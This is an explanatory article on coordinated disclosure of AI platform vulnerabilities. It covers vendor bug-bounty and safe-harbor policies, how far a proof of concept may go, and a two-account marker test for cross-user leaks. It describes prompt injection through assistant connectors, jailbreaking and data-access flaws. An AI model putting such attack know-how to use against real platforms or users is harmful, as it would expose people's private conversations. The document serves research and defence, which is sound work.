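# Responsible disclosure of AI platform vulnerabilities: how far a proof of concept may go, and what intent changes

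## What an AI platform vulnerability is and how disclosure works

An AI platform is a deployed AI service, including the model and the systems around it: the application people type into, their accounts and stored conversations, the connectors that let an assistant act in other services such as email, and the hosting. ChatGPT is an AI platform, and so is an internal assistant that a consulting firm builds for its staff. Security researchers outside these companies look for flaws in the platforms and report them. Telling the vendor first and publishing only after a fix or an agreed period is called responsible disclosure or, as many practitioners now prefer, coordinated disclosure.

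The difficult part of disclosure comes before the report, when researchers gather evidence that a flaw is real. Vendors want this evidence, but producing it on a live service full of other people's data can look a lot like breaking in. Two intrusions in 2026 illustrate this difficulty. The security firm CodeWall got into an AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey in February, and another firm, Hacktron, got into OpenAI in July.

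### Vulnerability, exploit and proof of concept

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws for more than three decades. It defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause can be a coding error, a careless setting, a design decision, or two sound systems that interact badly. CERT/CC mainly has software products in mind. The American edition of the international standard on disclosure, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018* (2019), applies nearly the same definition to services, such as AI platforms.

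An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability. CERT/CC notes that an exploit may do as little as show that the vulnerability exists. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real and has the effect the researcher describes. It does not have to be a finished attack tool.

CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product, such as Windows 10, from a vulnerable instance of it, such as a particular server running Windows 10. Someone who suspects a flaw in Windows can test it on a spare laptop. Outsiders usually have no separate copy of a hosted AI platform, so they test on the same service everyone else uses. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that most consumer models are closed services without visible version numbers, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. Researchers therefore have to collect any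 evidence they want before the fix.

### The layers of an AI platform

AI platforms have a layer that ordinary websites lack, the model, and flaws in this layer lie in what the model outputs. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data, which OpenAI had not meant to release. The team told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

An AI platform also includes the application and database around the model, which fail in much the same ways as any website's. OpenAI took all of ChatGPT offline in March 2023, SC Magazine reported, after a bug showed users parts of other people's chat histories without anyone attacking the system.

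Identity and sign-in systems establish who a visitor is and control what that person may open. A typical flaw lets someone sign in properly to one account and then open another, because the service checks that the visitor has signed in but not which account they signed in to.

Connectors introduce a kind of flaw that has no close counterpart on a plain website. Suppose an assistant can read and send its user's email, and a stranger sends that user a message containing text that tells the assistant to forward other mail. If the assistant does so, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which an AI system treats something it was only supposed to read as an instruction. Cattell and colleagues observe that the same injection may be harmless against a basic chatbot but serious against one with access to a mailbox or calendar.

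The last layer is third-party components, which are code the vendor took from someone else. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, has entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that much of machine learning runs on, and for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications around language models. A flaw in such a component can affect every platform that uses it, and the platform's owner may be unable to fix it alone.

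### Why access spreads further than on an ordinary website

A breach of an AI platform can expose more kinds of private information than a breach of an online shop. The shop's data is largely limited to the fields on its forms, such as names, addresses, orders and perhaps card details, whereas people can type anything into an AI platform. Employees paste in contracts, source code and plans for unannounced deals, and private users describe their illnesses and marriages. A researcher who opens even one stranger's conversation to demonstrate a vulnerability may read something that person has told no one else.

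The database that holds user data may also hold the model's standing instructions on how to answer, what to refuse, and which documents to rely on. When it does, a flaw that allows writing as well as reading is much worse, because an intruder could change the answers every user receives without touching the program's code. The assistant would look the same to users, and a record of software changes would show nothing unusual.

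Connectors extend the damage beyond the platform. An assistant linked to a mailbox and a code repository acts in both with its user's rights, so anyone who controls the assistant can do whatever those rights allow without another password. The requests look to the email provider like ordinary traffic from an approved application. Security specialists call using one system to enter another "pivoting". How far an intruder can go depends on the design, so they gain much less from a chatbot that has no connectors and keeps its instructions in separate storage.

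### Three ways to disclose

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a vendor's published rules on what outsiders may test, how they may test it, and where to report what they find. Some policies include a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action over research that follows the rules. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors. They found that 40% ran a bounty and 16% had a policy without payment. Another 21 vendors gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 96, more than a third, had no public way to report a flaw.

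In private disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the vendor, and the vendor decides whether to make it public. The argument for this is that attackers are less likely to exploit a flaw few people know about, though CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also lists avoiding bad press as a motive. Most bug bounties still require private disclosure, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), an overview from the disclose.io project. Its weakness is that a vendor with no deadline may do nothing, while users keep trusting a service they might have left had they known about the flaw.

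Researchers who were tired of being ignored began publishing flaws immediately, a practice called full disclosure. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, published the details of a Windows flaw and a proof of concept four days after notifying Microsoft, as eWeek's *Microsoft to Disclose Third Party Vulnerabilities* recounts. Defenders of full disclosure say that customers deserve to know what is wrong with the products they use, that publicity forces vendors to act, and that other researchers need the full details to check a finding. Microsoft replied in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that the probability of exploitation "rises significantly" once details are out. It cited ten years of its own experience but gave no figures, and it had a stake in the debate because full disclosure put pressure on it. The evidence for secrecy is no better, since, as CERT/CC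 points out, data on undisclosed flaws are hard to come by.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports privately, the vendor gets time to investigate and repair the flaw, and the details then become public. Many versions set a deadline for publication that applies whether or not the vendor has finished. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets it at 45 days from the first report, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks, though 90 days has become more common elsewhere. This deadline, which private disclosure lacks, gives a slow vendor a reason to act.

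These arguments were developed for software that customers install, and they apply somewhat differently to a hosted platform. The operator can often fix the flaw for everyone at once, leaving users no patch to apply. Publishing before the fix therefore helps users less, although they could still disconnect their mailbox or stop pasting in contracts. The greater worry is that the flaw is never disclosed after it is fixed. CERT/CC notes that operators often fix flaws in websites and cloud services without any public disclosure, so customers may never learn that their conversations were exposed.

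### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

Vendors and finders both use the word "irresponsible", vendors for publishing before a patch exists and finders for leaving the flaw unpatched. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC complains that the term "responsible" draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the problem itself. Mike Reavey, who directed Microsoft's security response team, made a similar point in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*, saying that the label brands anyone who takes another route as irresponsible. He also said that Microsoft's procedure was the same thing renamed. That was nearly true, though Microsoft's version did spell out that finder and vendor may release details before a patch if attackers are already using the flaw.

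Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal used the older term, "responsible disclosure", in 2002 for a draft standard titled the "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process". By 2010 Wysopal was calling the word "responsible" too loaded, according to Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), and drafters had already removed it from the title of an international standard. That standard, ISO/IEC 29147, came out in February 2014 (IEC, 2014) and covers how vendors should receive reports and publish remedies. A second edition followed in October 2018. ISO confirmed it as current in 2024 and now lists it for revision (ISO, 2018).

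The earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found in a vendor's policy is from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. In 2021 Twitter ran a bounty for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures. OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and Google and Microsoft had AI bounties by the end of that year. Even so, only 48 of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues sampled mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

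### Security flaws and behaviour flaws

OpenAI's 2023 programme paid nothing for getting the model to say bad things. According to TechTarget, the content of prompts and responses counted only if it had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service within the programme's scope (the systems and methods its policy permits researchers to test). Many vendors still apply some form of this rule.

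A security flaw lets someone read, change or run something the owner meant to keep from them. A behaviour flaw makes the model do something its makers do not want, such as giving dangerous advice or inventing a court case, but does not give anyone access to anything. One reason to treat them separately is that they are repaired differently. An engineer can add a missing permission check to the code and test that it works. OpenAI said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. Fixing them may require retraining or long research.

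Security flaws and behaviour flaws also require different amounts of proof. If a user sees a stranger's conversation even once, that proves a security flaw, but one wrong answer proves very little because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless to the vendor, while a report of an easy way to get past it every time is valuable. Most behaviour flaws lie between those two, and determining whether a model has one may take a large and fair sample of its outputs.

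Vendors' policies reflect this. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies placed each kind of AI flaw inside or outside their scope. The table gives some of the counts, which are small because few vendors go into such detail.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (what an account may do) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying the model) | 9 | 1 |
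| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Among the reasons for exclusion, Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta cited results that nobody can reproduce consistently. Behaviour flaws still matter because harmful output can hurt people even when no data is breached. Google and several other vendors maintain separate channels for reporting these flaws.

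Prompt injection can fall on either side of the line, so its row in the table is mixed. Cattell and colleagues write that Microsoft's AI bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. That rule is based on the outcome, and some security researchers would apply it everywhere, because if a command leaks sensitive data, it hardly matters whether the command went to a database or a language model. This seems the better test for what counts as an intrusion, since the owner's loss is the same in both cases.

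The person who files a report has to decide which channel it belongs in. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers misuse and safety problems, and directs anyone who has accessed data or functions beyond their permissions to the company's separate security bounty. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers have trouble working out which one to use.

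## Who gives permission to test and what it covers

The legality of testing someone else's system depends largely on whether the owner has agreed to it. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets access without authorisation, so the same request to the same server can be lawful for one person and an offence for another. Professional testers get their authorisation in a contract. Most outside researchers have no contract and rely on the vendor's published policy, which gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its terms.

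OpenAI's bug bounty rules in July 2024 are typical. They authorised researchers to test listed systems from their own accounts, provided they did not disrupt the service or destroy data. Researchers had to report promptly through Bugcrowd, the company that hosts the programme. They also had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anyone who used threats or extortion lost the safe harbor.

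The legal effect is clearest in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026. Microsoft treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar laws. It gives up any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and waives its ordinary site rules as far as the research requires. It also promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations.

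In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action but does not call the research authorised. The difference could matter to a researcher because the promise restrains only Anthropic, while authorisation can affect whether there was an offence.

"Out of scope" can mean either that a vendor will not pay for a finding or that it does not allow the test, so researchers have to check which is meant. In 2024, for example, OpenAI still paid nothing for jailbreaks, but its rules gave safe harbor to research on them. Microsoft's testing rules encourage people to try to get past the restrictions in an AI system's standing instructions, but its *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for leaking those instructions. The program also excludes community forum sites from its awards, but that exclusion alone does not forbid testing them. After Hacktron's intrusion,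 there was a dispute over whether OpenAI's own forum was in scope.

### What a vendor cannot authorise

A vendor can give permission only for what it owns or controls, and an AI platform usually includes much that belongs to others. Anthropic excludes any system that a service provider or contractor owns or runs, even one under an Anthropic web address, so the address doesn't prove that testing is permitted. Google warns that vendors or partners may operate some Google-branded services. It tells researchers to read the fine print on the page, check who registered the domain, and ask if they are still unsure.

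A researcher who misjudges what the permission covers may test a third party that never agreed to it. Microsoft states that it "cannot bind that third party", which may sue or go to the police, and that it will not defend or indemnify the researcher. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary with its own programme, uses almost identical wording. However, both companies pass on a report's contents to an affected third party only after it commits in writing not to take legal action, and they reveal the researcher's name only with written permission. If someone else sues anyway, they will make it known that the researcher followed the rules. They also warn that a court could order them to hand over information despite their objections.

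The same problem arises on the vendor's own infrastructure when it holds other customers' data. Google's reward programme does not authorise tests of applications that Google hosts for its cloud customers, though those customers can authorise tests themselves. Microsoft forbids researchers to touch another customer's data or tenant (that customer's walled-off portion of the cloud) without explicit permission.

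Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing on their own accounts. Microsoft encourages them to set up several test accounts or trial tenants and try to cross from one to another. If one account can open a private conversation in another, the researcher has proven the flaw without exposing a stranger's data. For Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft asks researchers to mark research accounts by including "MSOBB" in the name where possible. The method works less well when a flaw opens a whole database at once, because the researcher may not be able to choose whose records come back.

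Connectors link an AI system to services that other companies own, so a tester has more than one owner's terms to follow. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March rewards reports of prompt injections against a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools, but OpenAI requires any MCP testing to comply with the terms of service of every third party involved. Someone testing an assistant linked to a mailbox and a code repository therefore has to follow three companies' terms, and one of those companies may have no disclosure policy.

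A company may pay for reports of a flaw without authorising the testing needed to find it. Microsoft pays for flaws in third-party code that seriously affect a Microsoft service, but it does not authorise testing on the third party's behalf, and its safe harbor does not cover complaints from that party. Microsoft refers researchers who find flaws in an OpenAI model to OpenAI. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately.

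### The 2024 proposal for safe harbors

Vendors' early safe harbors covered conventional security research but left out most work on how models behave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., March 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the testing that had uncovered jailbreaks and other model flaws. A developer could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue.

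To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. It gave no warning or refund, and such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

It is hard to tell from this how common suspensions were. The team withheld most details to protect the people involved, and based its account of how researchers were being deterred on informal discussions among its members and their colleagues. It also noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But it pointed out that the discussions left out everyone who had been too worried to start such research.

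The first of the proposal's two parts was a legal safe harbor. A company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive conflicting terms of use, bring no claims for circumventing copyright protections, and speak up for researchers sued by others. Microsoft now makes much the same promises for security work in its terms. The proposal was new in extending them to research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, such as a model producing hate speech.

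A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts, because a researcher who loses access has to stop whether or not anyone sues. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. They would have research proposals reviewed independently, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and reinstate researchers they had wrongly suspended. Longpre and colleagues argued that without such protection, the rules discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that malicious users exploit anyway.

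More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same authors. The brief found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection nearly a year after the proposal.

### What four vendors permit now

The table compares the terms of four large vendors. OpenAI's rules date from July 2024, and it added the safety bounty in 2026. Anthropic's policy and Google's general reward rules are from February 2025, and Microsoft's terms are from November 2026.

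| Vendor | Systems covered | Research on model behaviour | Who judges good faith | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Systems listed as in scope | Safe harbor, though public programmes pay nothing for jailbreaks | The rules list the required conduct | An appeals process existed in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Internet-facing systems it owns, operates or controls | Excluded from the policy, with a separate address for reports | Anthropic, at its "sole discretion" | No promise |
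| Google | Google and Alphabet web services that handle reasonably sensitive data | Jailbreaks out of scope | No safe harbor clause in the rules | No guarantee that a disabled account comes back |
| Microsoft | All online services it owns or manages, except LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard | Encouraged within the researcher's own account | Microsoft, when someone has broken the rules | Breaking the rules can lead to suspension or closure |

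OpenAI was the first to act. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of both were still unclear. Its current disclosure page refers researchers to the bug bounty page for the detailed rules. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the 2026 safety bounty follows the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions. The safety bounty covers products that act on a user's behalf, including the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex, and pays up to $7,500. It excludes jailbreaks, but researchers can apply to join the private campaigns OpenAI occasionally runs on particular dangers, such as biological risks.

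Google announced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The top reward is $20,000, for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products, according to SecurityWeek. One reason Google leaves out jailbreaks, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, is that it pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. That is a sensible administrative reason not to pay for jailbreaks, but it has no bearing on whether people may look for them.

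Anthropic's terms have changed least in this respect. The company welcomes reports of jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them, but its disclosure policy, which contains the safe harbor, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". A researcher can therefore report a jailbreak but has no clear assurance that the safe harbor covers the testing that produced it.

Some researchers get permission by invitation instead. OpenAI selects a network of outside testers through applications and commissions them for particular jobs, according to Johnson (2026) in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Invited testers know what they are allowed to do, but the company chooses both the testers and the jobs, and Longpre and colleagues wanted research that did not depend on the company's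 choice.

Protection for researchers' accounts has progressed the least. Google advises researchers to create an account solely for testing, because it may not restore an account that it disables as a result of their tests. Microsoft allows one review, within 30 days, when it excludes someone from its bounty programme for misconduct, but its own security response centre decides the outcome. None of these terms includes the independent review that the 2024 proposal asked for.

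### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard text on 20 January 2026 that vendors can adopt instead of writing their own (HackerOne, 2026). It had offered a similar text for ordinary security research since 2022. It introduced the new text partly because of the US Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

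HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines research as using an AI system for good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction of "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The phrase "unintended outcome" means the definition includes behaviour flaws as well as security flaws. The work must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and the researcher must use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer.

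This is looser than the definition HackerOne uses for security research, which covers accessing a computer "solely" for good-faith purposes. The AI version omits "solely", so an academic who also wants a publication, or a firm that also wants publicity, fits more comfortably under it, provided the main use of the findings is safety.

Companies that adopt the statement make three promises. They give the research a limited exemption from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. They will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system in scope. If someone else takes legal action, they will say the research was in good faith, as long as the researcher asks and they have the information.

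The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until the company pays, causing unnecessary damage, exfiltrating sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. "Unnecessary" applies to the damage and arguably also to the exfiltration, so it is somewhat unclear whether copying a small sample of records as proof would fall outside the definition. Anyone planning anything borderline is supposed to ask first.

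Several things remain outside the protection:

- It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and adopting it does not add any system to a programme's scope.
- The promises apply to research "reported to us while this program is active", so someone who tests a model, finds nothing and files no report cannot be sure of them.
- The text has no procedure for appealing a suspension or getting an account back, although the exemption from terms of service should remove one ground for closing it.
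- The company promises not to report a researcher to the authorities, but it cannot stop a prosecutor who learns of the test some other way.

Each programme chooses whether to adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne switches on its older security safe harbor by default for new customers, but they have to select the AI version themselves. Once they do, the programme's page displays a badge, and only HackerOne can switch the AI safe harbor off. The launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as HackerOne customers, but they have not necessarily adopted the AI version, and Anthropic's own policy still excludes adversarial testing of its models. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, a competitor, while Google and Microsoft take reports through their own sites. The badge is therefore most likely to help with companies that build products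 on top of AI models, and researchers have to check each programme for it.

### Bad actors and the vendor as judge

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals caught inside a system could not gain a safe harbor's protection just by claiming they were doing research, because the protection depends on what they did, which a court or company can examine afterwards. Someone who kept the data or demanded money has broken the conditions and gets no protection. The argument comes from an earlier proposal for research on social media, which held that such a safe harbor would not enable any more misuse than already occurs without one.

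This seems right for lawsuits, since a company gives up little by promising not to sue people who followed its rules, but it is less persuasive for accounts. A company has to decide whether to block suspicious activity before it has any report to assess, and an honest tester's traffic may look just like an attacker's. Microsoft therefore reserves the right to respond to anything that appears malicious "regardless of intent", and to interrupt an attack even if it turns out to be a valid test.

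Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing good-faith researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbor. They would prefer to let universities and non-profits approve researchers in advance and issue them traceable access keys, with each institution responsible for misuse of its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to social media data. They acknowledge that companies might accept only a few partners and exclude their critics. As a fallback, they propose an open appeals process for suspended researchers. This would help those without an institution behind them, but the suspension would still interrupt their work.

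The other objection, from researchers, is that a company embarrassed by a finding may also decide whether the finder deserves protection. Longpre and colleagues wrote that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company should not have sole discretion over this decision. HackerOne takes the same view in its explanatory guidance, which says that the researcher and company should agree on whether conduct was in good faith, that they should look to established practice if they cannot agree, and that protection should never be withdrawn retroactively. The statement that adopters publish does not include these principles.

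Even a careful researcher is less certain of protection under Anthropic's policy than under Microsoft's. Microsoft treats research that follows its policy as authorised and reserves only the right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, so this discretion mostly lets it forgive people who have overstepped. Anthropic will generally presume good faith in researchers who follow its rules, but it keeps the final say on both whether they acted in good faith and whether they followed the rules.

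There is a case for giving the vendor some discretion, because it has the logs, it answers to the users whose data was at risk, and no set of rules can anticipate every test. But these reasons support giving the vendor the first decision more than the final one, and none of the four vendors offers an outside arbiter on good faith. Researchers can ask before they test. Anthropic invites questions about whether planned work fits its policy, and Microsoft counts prior contact as a significant factor when it judges a violation.

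## How far a proof of concept may go

A vendor's permission to test usually ends once the researcher has shown that a flaw is real. Most policies call for the smallest demonstration that shows this, and researchers have to judge what that is while looking at a live system. Vendors and governments agree on the extremes. For example, no policy lets a researcher copy a customer database. They differ on how much a researcher may look at before stopping, and on what should happen to any data the researcher has already seen.

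### The stopping rules in force

Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and repeats the wording in the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty. Under both policies, researchers should avoid opening data that the flaw exposes, must not download or keep any, and must report anything they open by accident. The quoted wording covers only proof that a flaw exists, which is a smaller task than proving how much damage it could do.

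The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* is a model for federal agencies, which must publish such a policy under a government directive. It permits exploits only as far as they are needed to confirm that a flaw is present. Researchers may not use an exploit to copy data out, set up lasting access, or move to other systems. They must stop as soon as they confirm the flaw or find sensitive data, including personal information, financial information, and anyone's trade secrets. A researcher who finds someone's personal information before confirming the flaw may therefore have to report an incomplete proof.

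CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* includes the same two stopping points among its sample clauses, but a more lenient clause allows a researcher to open stored content if it relates directly to the flaw and there is no other way to prove that the flaw exists. CERT/CC forbids exfiltration "under any circumstances" but says only that researchers "should not" establish command-line access, which in technical standards allows exceptions for good reason. Organisations choose which clauses to use, and CERT/CC warns that some of them conflict.

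Microsoft gives the most detail on server-side flaws, which let an outsider run commands on the company's own machines. By 2014, its bounty for online services barred testers from taking server-side execution past the proof-of-concept stage (The Register, 2014). In late 2024, the rules of its AI bounty gave the example of a researcher who could inject commands into a database. The researcher was allowed to prove that they had administrator rights there, but not to use those rights to run commands on the underlying machine.

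Microsoft's current rules prohibit further use of a flaw after the initial proof of concept, including exploring internal files or networks, extracting secrets and running additional code. Researchers also may not use other people's credentials, even ones that have leaked publicly. Microsoft does encourage researchers to try to break out of the shared compartments in which its cloud runs customers' programs, but they must stop as soon as they succeed.

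Some British public bodies suggest how many records a proof of concept needs. The Intellectual Property Office (2024) forbids researchers to access "unnecessary amounts of data" and advises that two or three records are enough to demonstrate most vulnerabilities. The Office for National Statistics and the Insolvency Service give the same figure. Allowing more than one record makes sense because a single record might be public anyway, and a second or third shows that the flaw works generally. But this figure is hard to reconcile with CISA's model policy, which would require a researcher to stop at the first record containing personal information.

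A numerical limit is easier to follow than "minimum", though a researcher could mistake it for an allowance. It also works better for a register of trademark applications, where three entries may reveal very little, than for a chatbot's stored conversations. Two AI security companies set a stopping point instead of a number for their own systems. Protect AI tells researchers to stop and report as soon as they encounter any user data. HiddenLayer tells them to go no further once a flaw gives them access, and wants findings within 24 hours.

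The rules also differ on keeping evidence. Anthropic forbids retaining any data, while Microsoft tells researchers who accidentally open someone else's data to delete it and say so in their report. The Intellectual Property Office accepts that researchers may need to keep some data temporarily, but requires them to delete it when they no longer need it, and at the latest one month after the fix. A screenshot of a stranger's conversation is retained data, so under Anthropic's rule it is safer to note the time of the request and the kinds of information returned, since the vendor can find the rest in its logs.

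CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (July 2026), published with four partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises companies that write disclosure policies. It recommends the widest possible scope, methods that mimic those of real attackers, and the least exploitation that will confirm a flaw. Researchers would therefore have a lot of freedom in how they look for a way in, but very little in what they do once they find one. The acts the agencies suggest prohibiting include copying data, making changes, entering repeatedly and sharing the access with others.

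### Demonstrations from mildest to most intrusive

None of these policies ranks the demonstrations a researcher might choose from. The ordering in the table is this reference's own.

| Demonstration | What it proves that the one before did not | Whom it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a software version | The platform may contain a flaw already known in that version | Almost nobody |
| Running a harmless command | The flaw works on this system | The operator, if the command misbehaves |
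| Reading across two accounts the researcher owns | The flaw breaks the separation between users | Almost nobody, if only the researcher's data comes back |
| Counting records | How much data is within reach | The operator, through extra load or exposed business figures |
| Opening one stranger's record | The data within reach includes a real person's information | That person |
| Copying many records | Somebody could remove data in bulk without being stopped | Everyone in the copy, and again if the copy leaks |
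| Pivoting to another system | The access extends beyond the first system | The second system's owner and users |
| Changing data | An intruder could alter what the platform holds | Everyone who relies on that data |

Version numbers are weak evidence because operators often repair old software without changing the number it displays. Running a normally harmless command on the server, such as adding two numbers, shows whether the flaw works. But the command still runs on somebody else's machine, and on a fragile one it might do more harm than a test between two accounts. The ordering is therefore a guide to typical cases, and a researcher has to consider the particular system.

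The most serious escalation in a proof of concept is from counting records to opening a stranger's record. Counting may annoy the operator, but it doesn't involve reading anyone's private information. A researcher who has read a private conversation can't undo that by deleting the file. The user has usually not agreed to the test and may never hear about it.

Once a researcher has a count of the records and a copy of one, which show that there is a lot of data and that some of it is real, copying many more adds little. It would only show whether the company's monitoring notices a bulk download. That is a fair thing to test, but the company can commission such a test of its defences from people under contract.

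Changing data comes last because it can harm people who never had a record on the system, as it would if a researcher altered an assistant's standing instructions. Altering a note in the researcher's own second account is much milder and belongs with the cross-account test, although it also proves that the flaw allows data to be changed. The ranking depends on whose data the researcher touches as well as what they do to it. That makes it hard to place the pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) that Hacktron used as proof in its intrusion into OpenAI.

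### When a further step is justified

Two words that these policies share, "minimum" and "necessary", can serve as a working test. "Minimum" means that if two demonstrations would establish the same fact, the researcher should choose the milder one. "Necessary" depends on what the vendor still needs from the researcher. Once a vendor can reproduce a flaw, it can usually work out the extent of the problem more accurately than an outsider can, because it has the source code, the logs and lawful access to its own data.

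A further step is therefore justified only if no milder step would show the same thing and the vendor could not easily establish it alone. A step that passes this test may still be illegal or break the vendor's policy. If a vendor forbids pivoting, for example, pivoting remains forbidden however useful the result would be. Lawyers consider a similar idea, proportionality, when they judge a researcher's conduct.

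Counting records usually fails the test, even though there may be no milder way to get the figure. A researcher who wants to convey the scale can report which table is exposed, and the vendor can then count its own records in a few minutes. CodeWall would need some other justification for counting McKinsey's records.

Using a password or key found on an exposed server goes too far for the same reason. Logging in would prove that it still works, but the owner can look up whether it is active and what it opens. The key might also open another company's service, and that company never agreed to any test. A report of where the key is stored is enough for the vendor to cancel it.

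Opening a stranger's record isn't justified when the researcher can set up two accounts and test whether one can read the other's data. This test may be unavailable on an internal tool where outsiders can't register, or unsuitable for a flaw that returns records at random. In these cases, the researcher may receive a stranger's data before having any choice about it. That record is enough to prove the flaw, so the researcher has no reason to look at another.

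The word "readily" is the test's weak point, because an outsider has to guess what the vendor can do. A large cloud company can search its logs for one request, while a start-up with two engineers may not keep logs. Some flaws are also hard to reproduce, especially those that depend on timing or on a model's varying answers. In such cases the researcher may well need to supply more evidence, but can often get it by repeating a mild demonstration. If anyone is unsure whether to continue, CERT/CC advises them to contact the organisation first.

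### A planted marker in a second account

Suppose a researcher suspects that an AI chat service lets one signed-in user open another's conversations. The researcher opens two accounts, A and B. They start a conversation in B and type a marker, a random string of 20 letters and digits that appears nowhere else. They first request that conversation from A in the ordinary way, which the service should refuse, and then through the suspected flaw. If the response contains the marker, one user has read another's private conversation, and no stranger's data was involved.

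The marker has to be random because a language model asked for someone else's conversation might invent a plausible one, and a researcher who had typed "my holiday plans" into B could mistake the invention for a leak. A 20-character marker with 36 options for each character has 36²⁰, or about 10³¹, possible values, so a lucky guess is not a realistic explanation if the marker appears in the output.

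A few precautions rule out ordinary mistakes. The researcher must never type the marker into A and must check that sharing is off in B. Using a separate browser for each account prevents a leftover sign-in from producing the same result. Repeating the test with a new marker guards against a stored copy of an old page.

The report can then list both accounts, the time of each request and the marker, so the vendor can find the whole test in its logs. Anthropic makes this easier by requiring bounty researchers to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to their requests. Its staff can then see that both accounts belong to the same person and that no customer has been attacked.

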